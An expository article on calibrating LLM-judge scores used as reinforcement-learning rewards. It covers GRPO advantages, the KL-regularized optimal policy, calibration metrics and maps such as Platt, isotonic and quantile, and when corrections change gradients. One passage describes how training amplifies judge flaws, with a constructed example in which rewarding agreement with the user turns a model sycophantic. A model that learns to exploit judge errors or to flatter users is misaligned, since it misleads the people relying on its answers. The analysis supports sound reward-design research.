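# Calibration of LLM judge scores under policy distribution shift

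## LLM judges as training rewards and what calibrating them means

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another model's outputs. A developer shows it a prompt and a response, asks a question about the response, and converts the judge's answer into a number. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) asked a judge built on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8, "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" They gave it the options "correct" and "incorrect" and used the probability of "correct" as the score. Because the order of the options alone can shift a judge's answer, they asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. Other judges grade a response against a written rubric, compare responses in pairs, or write a critique before giving a score.

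Developers use such scores to evaluate finished models, and increasingly to train new ones. They do this training with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces responses, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those with high rewards. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The base policy is the model before RL.

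RL needs many rewards, and a single run in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments used 25,600. For a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can supply the reward by checking the answer. No such program exists for a clinical note or a legal brief. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives both as cases where the judgment that counts, a physician's or a lawyer's, costs too much to collect at scale, so an LLM judge supplies the reward instead. Large developers now train with LLM judges. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's survey of recent systems, DeepSeek-V4 is trained with the policy itself as a rubric-guided judge, and Kimi K3 with a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidate responses in a tournament. They found no report from either developer on whether a judge's score of 0.8 corresponds to anything in particular.

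### How a score changes the policy

An algorithm has to turn scores into changes in the policy. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy generates a group of G responses (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 8 in Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs). The judge scores each of them, which gives rewards r_1 to r_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every response:

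A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The update makes tokens in a response more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping limits how much the policy can gain from any one step.

Suppose the judge scores four responses 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the GRPO advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update neither reinforces nor discourages the two responses that scored 0.7. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a GRPO advantage measures a response's value only relative to other responses to the same prompt. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

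Dividing by the standard deviation (group standardization) is optional. Agnihotri and Kapoor use only the difference from the group mean, so that the size of the judge's scores carries through to the update. The reward also doesn't have to be the score itself. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) includes a baseline in which a response that passes an automatic check earns a fixed bonus if its judge score also exceeds that judge's average. This kind of threshold discards how far the score is above or below the average.

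### Where training against a fixed reward leads

GRPO describes single steps. To see where many steps lead, it helps to write down what the training is trying to maximize. In the standard formulation the policy should earn a high average reward without drifting too far from the base policy. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. With π for the base policy and μ for any candidate policy, the objective is

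E_{x∼μ}[r(x)] − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π)

Here β is the optimization pressure. A larger β lets training move the policy further to increase reward. Many papers, including *DeepSeekMath*, use β for the weight on the KL term, which is the inverse of the β used here.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

π_r(x) = π(x) · exp(β · r(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof that Dandapanthula and colleagues give takes two lines. Rearranging the objective turns it into (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π_r). The candidate μ appears only in the second term, and that term reaches its best value, zero, only when μ equals π_r.

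The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. It also shows that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

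The exponential can make rare responses with high scores much more common, whether or not they deserve those scores. Suppose the base policy produces a type of response once in a thousand tries, and the judge gives it 1 and everything else 0. At β = 4, the factor exp(4) is about 55, and the rare type rises to about 5% of outputs. At β = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the share is about 75%.

Dandapanthula and colleagues computed an example of this. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. The base policy gave the wrong one 3.1% of the time. When they prompted the judge to reward agreement with the user and applied the formula at β = 4, the error rate rose to 37.7%. They built in the judge's flaw on purpose and did not run RL, so the figure illustrates the mechanism but is little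 evidence of how often real judges have flaws that bad.

Actual training also falls short of the formula, sometimes by a lot. Some recipes drop the KL penalty, so the objective above no longer describes the run. *AgentMath* (2025) does this to encourage exploration. Agnihotri and Kapoor kept a penalty with a weight of 0.001, which nominally means β = 1,000. With that β, the formula would multiply the odds of one response over another by about 22,000 for a score difference of 0.01. Their policy changed far less in 100 small steps, with its accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rising from 72.2% to 76.8%. It stayed near the base policy mostly because the run was short. The formula is best read as showing only the direction in which training moves the policy, which is towards whatever the judge scores highest.

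### What it means for a score to be calibrated

Calibration is a claim about averages. Write s for the judge's raw score and y for the reference label, the human rating or verified outcome that the score is meant to predict. The judge is calibrated if, for every value v,

E[y | s = v] = v

A judge is calibrated if, for every score s, the outputs it scores s have an average label of s. Among all outputs scored 0.8, for example, the average label is 0.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual illustration for a classifier, that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The same definition applies to judges, with human ratings from 0 to 1 in place of right and wrong. When a judge's raw scores are not calibrated, a developer can collect labels for a small set of outputs and fit a calibration map g, which replaces s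 with a corrected score g(s).

The average in this definition runs over a particular collection of outputs, so a judge's calibration is always relative to that collection. Guo and colleagues state that the correction methods they test assume that the fitting data and later data come from the same distribution.

Ranking is separate from calibration. A judge ranks well if it gives good outputs higher scores than bad ones, whatever the scores are. Three measures distinguish these properties.

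**Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups outputs into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the average label in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |mean label in bin b − mean score in bin b|

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between score and label, so lower is better. It penalizes both miscalibration and scores that carry little information.

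**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it depends only on the order of the scores, not their values.

Now take ten responses to one prompt, four good (label 1) and six bad (label 0), and three judges:

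| Judge | Score for each good response | Score for each bad response | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.298 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inflated judge ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. Its scores of 0.9 are 0.1 too low, and its scores of 0.7 are 0.7 too high, since none of those responses is good. Weighting these errors by the 40% and 60% of responses involved gives an ECE of 0.04 + 0.42 = 0.46. The constant judge gives every response the base rate, the share of outputs that are good. It is perfectly calibrated, but the policy can learn nothing from it because every response in the group gets an advantage of zero. It also has a better Brier score than the inflated judge, so choosing between the two by ECE or Brier score alone would select the constant judge.

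Because the constant judge can be calibrated, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but never use it to decide a comparison. They rely on the Brier score and log-loss, which a judge optimizes only by reporting the true probability. These scores also reflect other aspects of performance, and *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that a model can do poorly on them and still be calibrated, as the constant judge does. All three measures are therefore worth checking, but ranking within a group matters most for a reward because GRPO compares responses only within groups.

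### Two questions about a corrected judge

Someone who has fitted a calibration map on the base policy's outputs and wants to train on g(s) needs to know two things.

**Does the correction still hold for the trained policy?** Under policy distribution shift, training changes the kinds of responses the policy produces while the prompts stay the same. Suppose confident-sounding answers get a corrected score of 0.8, and 80% of the base policy's confident-sounding answers are right. If training teaches the policy to sound confident about wrong answers too, the average label of answers scored 0.8 falls below 0.8, even though the judge and the map haven't changed. This is a concern because, under the exponential formula, the outputs that gain the most probability are those with high scores, deserved or not.

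Measurements so far are mixed on whether a corrected judge stays calibrated during RL. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a correction once, froze it, and checked it against the answer key on all 25,600 responses that the policy produced during training. The ECE over the run was 0.074, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of drift. In a separate run on problems that the base policy mostly failed, the same corrected judge gave an average reward of 0.28 when 17% of the policy's answers were right. That failure came largely from the change of prompts, so it shows that a correction can fail to transfer, but not that RL caused the failure.

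Replacing the inflated judge from the table, which has an ECE of 0.46, with the exact judge does not change the GRPO update. The inflated judge's scores have a group mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.098, and the exact judge's have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. After standardization, both judges give each good response an advantage of +1.22 and each bad one an advantage of −0.82. Without division by the standard deviation, the exact judge's advantages would be five times larger than the inflated judge's, which in a training run looks much like a higher learning rate.

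Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that calibration should matter because it makes rewards comparable across prompts and lets a judge's score reflect uncertainty where it would otherwise be confidently wrong. Their results don't settle whether it improves the trained policy. They trained a second policy on a judge that read its scores directly from the model's next-word probabilities, with the same 27-billion-parameter backbone and the same kind of correction as their preferred judge. On the policy's outputs during training, this judge's ECE was 0.141, nearly double the preferred judge's 0.074, while the AUROCs were close (0.943 and 0.956). The policy trained on it reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for the policy trained on the preferred judge. With one training run per judge, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +3.1 points.

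## Fitting the correction on the base policy's outputs

Before training starts, the base policy is the obvious source of labelled outputs for fitting the calibration map. The correction takes little compute because the judge doesn't change. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 such corrections, and each calibration took under 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

The corrections estimate different quantities from the labelled outputs, so they rely on different assumptions holding once the policy starts to change.

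### Reading a finer score from the judge's probabilities

Before fitting anything, the developer has to choose which number to read off the judge. The simplest choice is the digit it prints. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, found two problems with this. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and because the judge prints only whole numbers, many outputs tie. Their remedy was to weight each possible score by the probability that the judge gives it:

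s = Σ_i p(s_i) · s_i

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the formula to a scale of 0 to 100. In its example, the judge puts 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40", so the score is 34.

In Liu and colleagues' own test, the weighting raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human raters (a measure of how well two rankings agree) only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514. The test used a benchmark of news summaries. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by sampling each answer 20 times.

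*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of score as a reward. Its method, direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), asks an off-the-shelf language model to rate a response from 1 to 10, takes the probability-weighted average of the ratings, and rescales it to run from −1 to 1. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time, and its replies in helpful dialogue 66% of the time. The policy improved even though the reward used no human labels, so a score of 0.5 did not correspond to any particular human rating.

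Lee and colleagues proposed direct scoring because the usual alternative, a reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs, goes "stale" as the policy moves away from those outputs. Fitting a calibration map on the base policy's outputs makes the scores depend on the initial policy again.

Probability weighting also helps less when the judge is confident. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rate companies' climate disclosures from 1 to 5 and weighted the ratings by probability. Most scores were still close to whole numbers because the judge put nearly all the probability on one digit. Defining each number in the prompt also moved scores away from 3 and towards 2 and 4. A calibration map is therefore specific to one judge and one prompt, and rewording the prompt requires a new fit.

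### Four maps on one example

Suppose a judge and a human rater both score ten of the base policy's responses from 1 to 5. The judge's average is 3.7 and the human's is 2.5. The table gives the ratings and the values that four common maps assign to each raw score.

| Raw score | Human ratings | Mean human rating | Mean and spread | Platt | Isotonic | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 1.0 | 1 |
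| 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 1.73 | 1.68 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 2.62 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3.92 | 3.77 | 4.0 | 5 |

**Matching the mean and spread** moves the judge's average to the human average and stretches or shrinks the scores until their standard deviations agree:

g(s) = μ_h + (σ_h / σ_j) · (s − μ_j)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and the subscripts h and j stand for human and judge. In the example σ_h is 1.20 and σ_j is 1.10, so g(s) = 2.5 + 1.09 · (s − 3.7). *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends this formula for new judges because it needs only four numbers from a set of human-scored conversations. The paper also tries matching the minimum and maximum instead, which in the example would map 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 2.33, 3.67 and 5.

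A straight line can go past the ends of the scale, and here it maps a raw 2 to 0.64, below the lowest possible rating. Matching the spread also ignores how well the judge agrees with the human. Ordinary least-squares regression multiplies the slope by the correlation between the two sets of scores (0.79 here), which gives 0.87 instead of 1.09. If the judge's scores were pure noise, regression would give every output the human average, while matching the spread would still produce scores as spread out as the human's. Matching the spread makes the two sets of scores look alike, which is useful for comparing judges but isn't calibration in the sense of E[y | s].

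**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

g(s) = σ(a·s + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The parameters a and b minimize the log-loss against the labels. Because the curve runs from 0 to 1, Subasic and colleagues rescale human ratings to that range before fitting and then convert the result back. On the ten responses, the fit gives a = 1.195 and b = −5.165. The corrected scores stay on the scale, but the curve has to rise smoothly, so it can't follow the dip in the human ratings between raw scores 3 and 4. It corrects a raw 3 to 1.68, but humans gave those responses 2.5 on average.

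**Isotonic regression** drops the assumption about shape and keeps only the requirement that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. Among all such maps it picks the one with the smallest squared error:

g = argmin Σ_i (y_i − g(s_i))², with g non-decreasing

The standard algorithm starts from the average label at each raw score and looks for places where the averages go down. In the example they go 1.0, 2.5, 2.0, 4.0. Because 2.0 is lower than 2.5, the algorithm pools the five responses scored 3 or 4 and gives them all their joint average, (2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 2.2. The averages no longer go down anywhere, so the algorithm stops. Raw scores of 3 and 4 now both map to 2.2, so a policy trained on g(s) earns the same reward for either.

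On the data it was fitted on, isotonic regression's average prediction always equals the average label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on this property to estimate a system's overall quality. However, isotonic regression will also fit noise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several maps on the combined scores of panels of judges and found that isotonic regression memorized the labels when there were few distinct score values, while Platt scaling did not overfit on any of the datasets. The dip in the example is based on five ratings and could easily be chance.

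*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) shows another side effect. The study used 330 expert ratings to fit separate isotonic maps for each of three LLM judges and each of four kinds of score. The judges had been stricter than the experts, so the maps raised every score. This removed the average gap, but it also squeezed the scores into a narrower band because the scale stops at 5.

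**Quantile matching** lines up the two distributions. Let F_j(s) be the share of the judge's scores at or below s, and F_h the same for human scores. Then

g(s) = F_h⁻¹(F_j(s))

where F_h⁻¹(p) is the lowest rating that at least a share p of the human scores don't exceed. In the example 70% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower. Only 60% of the human ratings are 2 or lower and 80% are 3 or lower, so a raw 4 becomes 3. A raw 5 sits at 100% and becomes 5, though the three responses that received it averaged 4.0 from the human.

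Quantile matching keeps all four raw scores distinct here, but if the rater had given a 2 instead of one of the two 3s, 70% of the human ratings would be 2 or lower, and raw scores 3 and 4 would both map to 2. Such merging is common on coarse scales for any map that outputs whole numbers.

### How much fitting helps

Subasic and colleagues compared these maps and others on five datasets of human ratings, all on a five-point scale, with four main judges: GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. The comparison used 62,621 judge scores for 1,890 items. They held out 30% of the data and used it to measure the mean absolute error against the human rating, the share of exact matches, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the corrected scores would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match the human one.

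| Method | Median error | Change from raw judge | Median Wasserstein distance | Change from raw judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 31% lower | 0.26 | 28% lower |
| Nearest labelled examples | 0.52 | 33% lower | 0.31 | 15% lower |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 28% lower | 0.36 | 1% lower |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 26% lower | 0.40 | 9% higher |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 20% lower | 0.41 | 11% higher |

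Quantile matching, which the comparison ranks first overall, removed nearly a third of the raw judges' median error of about 0.77. Fourteen of the 17 methods beat the raw judge by a statistically significant margin. The order among the leaders is less certain, because averaging the human ratings of the nearest labelled examples had a slightly lower median error than quantile matching, the researchers' own proposal. The paper is also inconsistent about some rankings. According to its conclusion, Platt scaling never came last on any combination of dataset and metric, but its results table lists five last places for that method.

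The rise in Wasserstein distance for isotonic regression and Platt scaling is expected for a calibrated reward, though it is a failure against the paper's goal of reproducing the human distribution. Calibrated scores are averages, which vary less than the ratings behind them. In the worked example, the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.20 and the isotonic scores 1.08. A map that recovers the full human spread from an imperfect judge has to give some outputs more extreme scores than their average rating supports, as quantile matching did with the raw 5s. None of the three measures is a calibration error, so the benchmark can't be used to determine which map is best calibrated.

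None of the methods calibrated well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset that grades each item against its own rubric across nine capabilities. Subasic and colleagues conclude that fitting a separate map for each rubric is worth the effort.

Another test was whether a correction lets a cheap judge replace an expensive one, which would make RL cheaper. Averaged over all methods, calibration closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023. It worked less well for smaller models. Llama 3.2 1B still had an error 0.324 higher than GPT-5's, and for Qwen3.5-2b the gap widened from 0.082 to 0.197, perhaps because up to a fifth of that model's answers failed to parse.

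### Why the ranking stays the same

Calibration left the median Spearman correlation between judge and human scores unchanged at 0.494. So a small judge whose error falls close to GPT-5's after calibration can still be no better than before at telling which of two responses is better.

The reason is that these maps are monotone, meaning they never decrease as the raw score rises. If the judge scores response A below response B, then g(A) is at most g(B), whatever labels went into the fit. If the human preferred A, the map can at best merge the two scores, which turns the mistake into a tie.

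Such ties can raise a ranking measure slightly. In the worked example, the isotonic merge raises the Spearman correlation from 0.82 to 0.93 because it removes the judge's wrong ordering of the responses scored 3 and 4. But that correlation is computed on the same ten labels used to fit the merge, and on new outputs the merge could equally remove a correct ordering. In Subasic and colleagues' pooled results, any such effects did not change the median, and the non-monotone methods didn't improve it either.

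A map can correct the order only if it uses information beyond the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* adds the length of the response. It fits a flexible model that predicts the label from score and length, then runs isotonic regression on that model's output. Two responses with the same raw score can then get different corrected scores, and a short response can rank above a long one that had a higher raw score. Judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality, and including length improved the ranking in the paper's experiments.

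The correction can also take into account the kind of prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same raw score may mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing request, which a single Platt or isotonic fit can't capture. Fitting a separate map for each kind of prompt can capture the difference. Each map is monotone, but together they can change how responses to different kinds of prompts rank against each other.

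### A lookup table inside a training run

Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, used separate maps of this sort when training small models with RL to solve maths problems and call software tools. A helper model split each attempt into subgoals and matched each one to a skill with its own grading checklist. A judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each subgoal from 0 to 3 against that checklist.

They corrected these scores with a lookup table. For each type of subgoal, they measured how often attempts with a given score went on to complete the whole task, and built the table from the results. It raised a score of 2 if attempts with that score succeeded about as often as attempts with a 3, and lowered any score that overstated the chance of success. The weighted average of the corrected scores made up 30% of the reward, and the correctness of the final answer the other 70%.

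The table keeps the judge's order within one type of subgoal but may change it across types. Suppose 80% of attempts succeed after an algebra subgoal with a score of 2, but only 60% succeed after a web-search subgoal with a score of 3. The table then ranks the algebra subgoal higher, although the judge scored it lower.

The reference label is a verified outcome, which takes no extra work to collect. But it is the outcome of the whole task, so the table partly measures how well the policy does the rest of the task. If the policy gets better at later steps, the success rate after a subgoal scored 1 will rise even if those subgoals are no better than before.

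A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 43.3% to 63.3% on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems. A baseline whose judge scored individual steps without the skill checklists reached 51.7%. The two methods differ in the checklists, the subgoals and the table, so the comparison isn't evidence for the table by itself. Jiang and Ferraro checked the scores only lightly. They inspected 100 subgoals by hand and found no systematic disagreement with the judge. They also had the judge rescore 20 fixed subgoals of each task type at five points in training, and only two received different scores. This second check shows that the judge was consistent on unchanged inputs, but not whether the table still held for the new subgoals that the policy had learned to produce.

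### Ranking against the base policy

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use "calibrated" in a different sense. Their calibrated reward for a response y to a prompt x is the probability that it beats a response z drawn from a fixed reference policy, with ties counting half:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ · P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), with z drawn from the reference policy

The reference policy is the base policy, and r is the raw reward, which in the paper comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. The formula also works for an LLM judge's scores. If the ten responses in the worked example were the reference policy's answers to a single prompt, raw scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would become 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.85. A response scored 4 scores higher than four responses and ties with three, including itself. Each tie counts as half, so the result is (4 + 1.5) / 10.

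In practice, Balashankar and colleagues sample 100 responses per prompt before training and compare each new response with those. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(log(2/δ) / (2K)) of the true value for every response at once, where K is the number of samples. For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14, which is fairly loose.

This map uses no human ratings. It preserves the order of the raw rewards, and applying a strictly increasing function to them first doesn't change the result, so running Platt scaling beforehand would have no effect. When there are no ties, the reference policy's own responses get scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, averaging 0.5, which puts prompts on a common scale. Balashankar and colleagues checked a reward model on 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and found that its raw scores departed from the responses'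 ranks on most prompts, by amounts that varied between prompts.

However, the common scale measures an answer's rank, not its quality. If every answer from the reference policy to a prompt is wrong, the one the judge rates highest still scores close to 1. If nearly all the answers are right, a correct answer can score 0.1. InfAlign's reward is therefore uncalibrated under the definition E[y | s] = s, except where rank equals the average label.

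### What each map takes for granted

A map that predicts the average label, such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression, stays correct as long as the outputs with a given raw score keep the same average label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that the map becomes invalid once the policy's reward distribution shifts during RL, but a shift in the scores alone doesn't invalidate it. For example, if training only makes responses scored 5 more common, and those responses are as good as before, the map is still correct.

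A correction fitted on the base policy's outputs can fail when the share of good outputs changes. Suppose a judge gives its top score to 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If half the outputs are good, 80% of top-scoring outputs are good. If only a fifth are good, that falls to 50%, although the judge's error rates are the same. The correction also fails when the judge's error rates change. If half the outputs are good but the policy's bad outputs now get the top score 60% of the time, only 57% of top-scoring outputs are good. Training could amplify some judge errors. Liu and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even where human judges preferred the human-written ones. They warned that using such scores as a reward could make models overfit to the judge's criteria.

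The range of scores matters because a fitted map is poorly constrained where labels are scarce. In the worked example, no response had a raw score of 1, so the maps' values for that score are guesses. The value for a raw 5 is based on three ratings, and RL pushes the policy's scores towards that end of the scale.

| Correction | What it is fitted on | Same base rate? | Same score range? | Same judge errors? |
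|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | Nothing | Not needed | Not needed | No map to break, but all errors reach the reward |
| Mean and spread | Means and standard deviations of judge and human scores | Needed | Needed: the line can run off the scale | Needed |
| Platt scaling | Pairs of scores and labels | Needed | Partly: the curve extends beyond the data by assumption | Needed |
| Isotonic regression | Pairs of scores and labels | Needed | Needed: usually flat beyond the highest labelled score | Needed |
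| Quantile matching | The two score distributions | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| SCRIBE's lookup table | Task outcomes for each score and subgoal type | Needed, including the policy's success on the rest of the task | Not an issue with four possible scores, if each has enough data | Needed |
| InfAlign's calibration | Unlabelled reference responses to each prompt | Not needed | Needed: everything above the best sampled response gets 1 | No labels to contradict, but all errors reach the reward |

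## Which corrections change the reward gradient

Whether a correction to a judge's scores changes training depends on the shape of the calibration map and on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. Even a correction that makes the scores far more accurate can leave training unchanged.

For each prompt, the update moves the policy's parameters along

Σ_i A_i · ∇ log μ(x_i)

Here μ is the current policy, and ∇ log μ(x_i) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of response x_i fastest. The judge's scores affect this sum only through the advantages A_i. Multiplying every advantage by the same positive number changes the length of the update but not its direction. A correction has to change the advantages relative to one another to steer the policy towards different responses.

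### Straight-line corrections

Matching the mean and spread, matching the minimum and maximum, and least-squares regression all produce a straight line, g(s) = a·s + b with a above 0. The group mean of the corrected scores is a · mean(s) + b, so before any standardization the advantage becomes

(a·s_i + b) − (a · mean(s) + b) = a · (s_i − mean(s))

When a linear correction is applied to the judge's scores, the offset b cancels out of the advantages and the slope a multiplies every advantage equally. In the worked example of ten labelled responses, matching the spread gave a = 1.09 and regression gave a = 0.87. The two corrections change a raw score of 2 to 0.64 and about 1.0 respectively, but either would move the policy in the same direction.

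The size of a matters only if another term in the objective, usually the KL penalty, doesn't scale with it. With rewards multiplied by a, the optimal policy is π(x) · exp(β · a · r(x)) / Z, which is the optimum for the uncorrected reward at optimization pressure a·β. Doubling the scores therefore gives the same optimal policy as halving the penalty's weight. In the earlier example of a rare response type that the judge scores 1, doubling the scores at β = 4 would raise that type's share of outputs from about 5% to about 75%. Without a penalty, a acts like a change in the learning rate, and an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, cancels most of that change.

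Group standardization also removes the slope a of a linear correction a·s + b. The corrected scores have standard deviation a · std(s), so a cancels when the advantages are divided by it, and the balance between the advantages and a KL penalty added as a separate loss term stays the same. A linear correction therefore has no effect on GRPO training with a single judge's score, however well it fits. Regression shrinks a noisy judge's scores, but standardization undoes this because it divides the smaller advantages by a standard deviation that shrank by the same factor.

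The cancellation fails if the KL penalty is part of the reward. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that subtracts the penalty from each reward and then standardizes the result. Increasing *a* therefore makes the penalty a smaller part of the total, and standardizing afterwards can't undo that.

### A curved map can reverse an update

Suppose the judge gives three responses to one prompt raw scores of 1, 3 and 4, and a nonlinear map corrects them to 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90.

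| Response | Raw score | Raw advantage | Corrected score | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | −1.67 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| Middle | 3 | +0.33 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Highest | 4 | +1.33 | 0.90 | +0.48 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the raw scores make the middle response more likely and the corrected scores make it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it can't change a sign.

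An increasing calibration map can reverse the sign of a response's advantage (its score minus the group mean) only for responses between the best and the worst in a group, because the best never scores below the mean and the worst never scores above it. In a group of three, the middle response gains probability if its score is more than halfway from the lowest to the highest. A raw score of 3 is two thirds of the way from 1 to 4, but the calibrated score of 0.30 is less than a third of the way from 0.05 to 0.90, so calibration makes the middle response lose probability instead of gaining it.

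The maps in the worked example of ten labelled responses can also change the sign of an advantage. A group with raw scores of 2, 4 and 5 has the same raw advantages as the group above, with +0.33 for the response scored 4. Platt scaling changes that advantage to +0.08, quantile matching to exactly 0, and isotonic regression to −0.20. All three maps were fitted to the same ten ratings, so the choice of map alone determines whether the policy learns to produce more such responses.

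If the calibration map is right, the reversal is an improvement, because responses with a 30% chance of being good are worse than the group's average of about 42%. Producing more of them in place of the others would make the policy worse. If the map is wrong near the score of these responses, the reversal trains the policy away from responses it should have kept.

The disagreement between raw and corrected scores can be short-lived. Suppose the base policy produces the three responses equally often and training follows the exponential formula. With raw scores, the middle response's share rises from 33.3% to a peak of 34.6% at β = 0.23. It then falls because the policy's average reward has climbed past 3, and it is back to 33.3% at β = 0.48. With corrected scores, it falls from the start. Without a KL penalty, all the probability ends up on the top response in both cases, so for a single prompt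 an increasing map changes only the path, whereas with a penalty it also changes the final mixture. The path still matters without a penalty because real runs are short and each update affects responses to many other prompts.

### Pairs, binary scores and standardization

With two responses per prompt, the advantages are plus and minus half the difference in score, so a strictly increasing map can change their size but not their signs. Group standardization divides them by half the difference, so they become +1 and −1 under any such map.

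If a judge uses only two distinct scores, any strictly increasing correction also leaves the GRPO update unchanged. Some straight line maps those two scores to the same new values, so the linear result applies. This is why the inflated and exact judges in the first section gave identical GRPO updates.

Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *GradAlign* a related result about standardization, for binary rewards and at least two independently sampled responses. Dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves each problem's expected update pointing along the gradient of expected accuracy but changes its length by a factor that varies by problem. With eight responses, their formula gives a factor of 1.86 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 2.33 for one it solves a tenth of the time, so standardization puts extra weight on very easy and very hard problems. Subtracting the group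 mean alone multiplies every problem's gradient by the same factor, 1 − 1/G.

The result does not extend to rewards with more than two values, and Yang and colleagues give a counterexample. A policy chooses with equal probability among three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 4/3, so the true gradient changes the three logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) in the ratio −4 : −1 : 5, which slightly discourages the middle response. If training instead standardizes rewards within groups of two, every unequal pair gives +1 to the better response and −1 to the worse, however far apart their rewards are. The middle response is the better of its pair as often as it is the worse, so its expected standardized reward is zero, and the update changes the logits in the ratio −2 : 0 : 2.

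The two directions are only about 11 degrees apart, but if the best response were worth 1,000 instead of 3, the angle would grow to about 30 degrees while the standardized update stayed the same. Calibration can't correct this in groups of two, because every strictly increasing map leads to the same −2 : 0 : 2 update. In larger groups, standardization removes the overall scale of the score differences but keeps their proportions, so a nonlinear map still affects the update.

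### Corrections that create ties

In the worked example, isotonic regression gave raw scores of 3 and 4 the same corrected value. A group scored 3, 3, 4, 4 has raw advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, or −1 and +1 after standardization. After the isotonic map, all four responses score 2.2 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge's preference for the 4s was noise, the map removes a random update, but if the dip in the ten ratings was chance, it removes a real signal. Maps that round to whole numbers also erase differences, without any evidence that the differences were noise.

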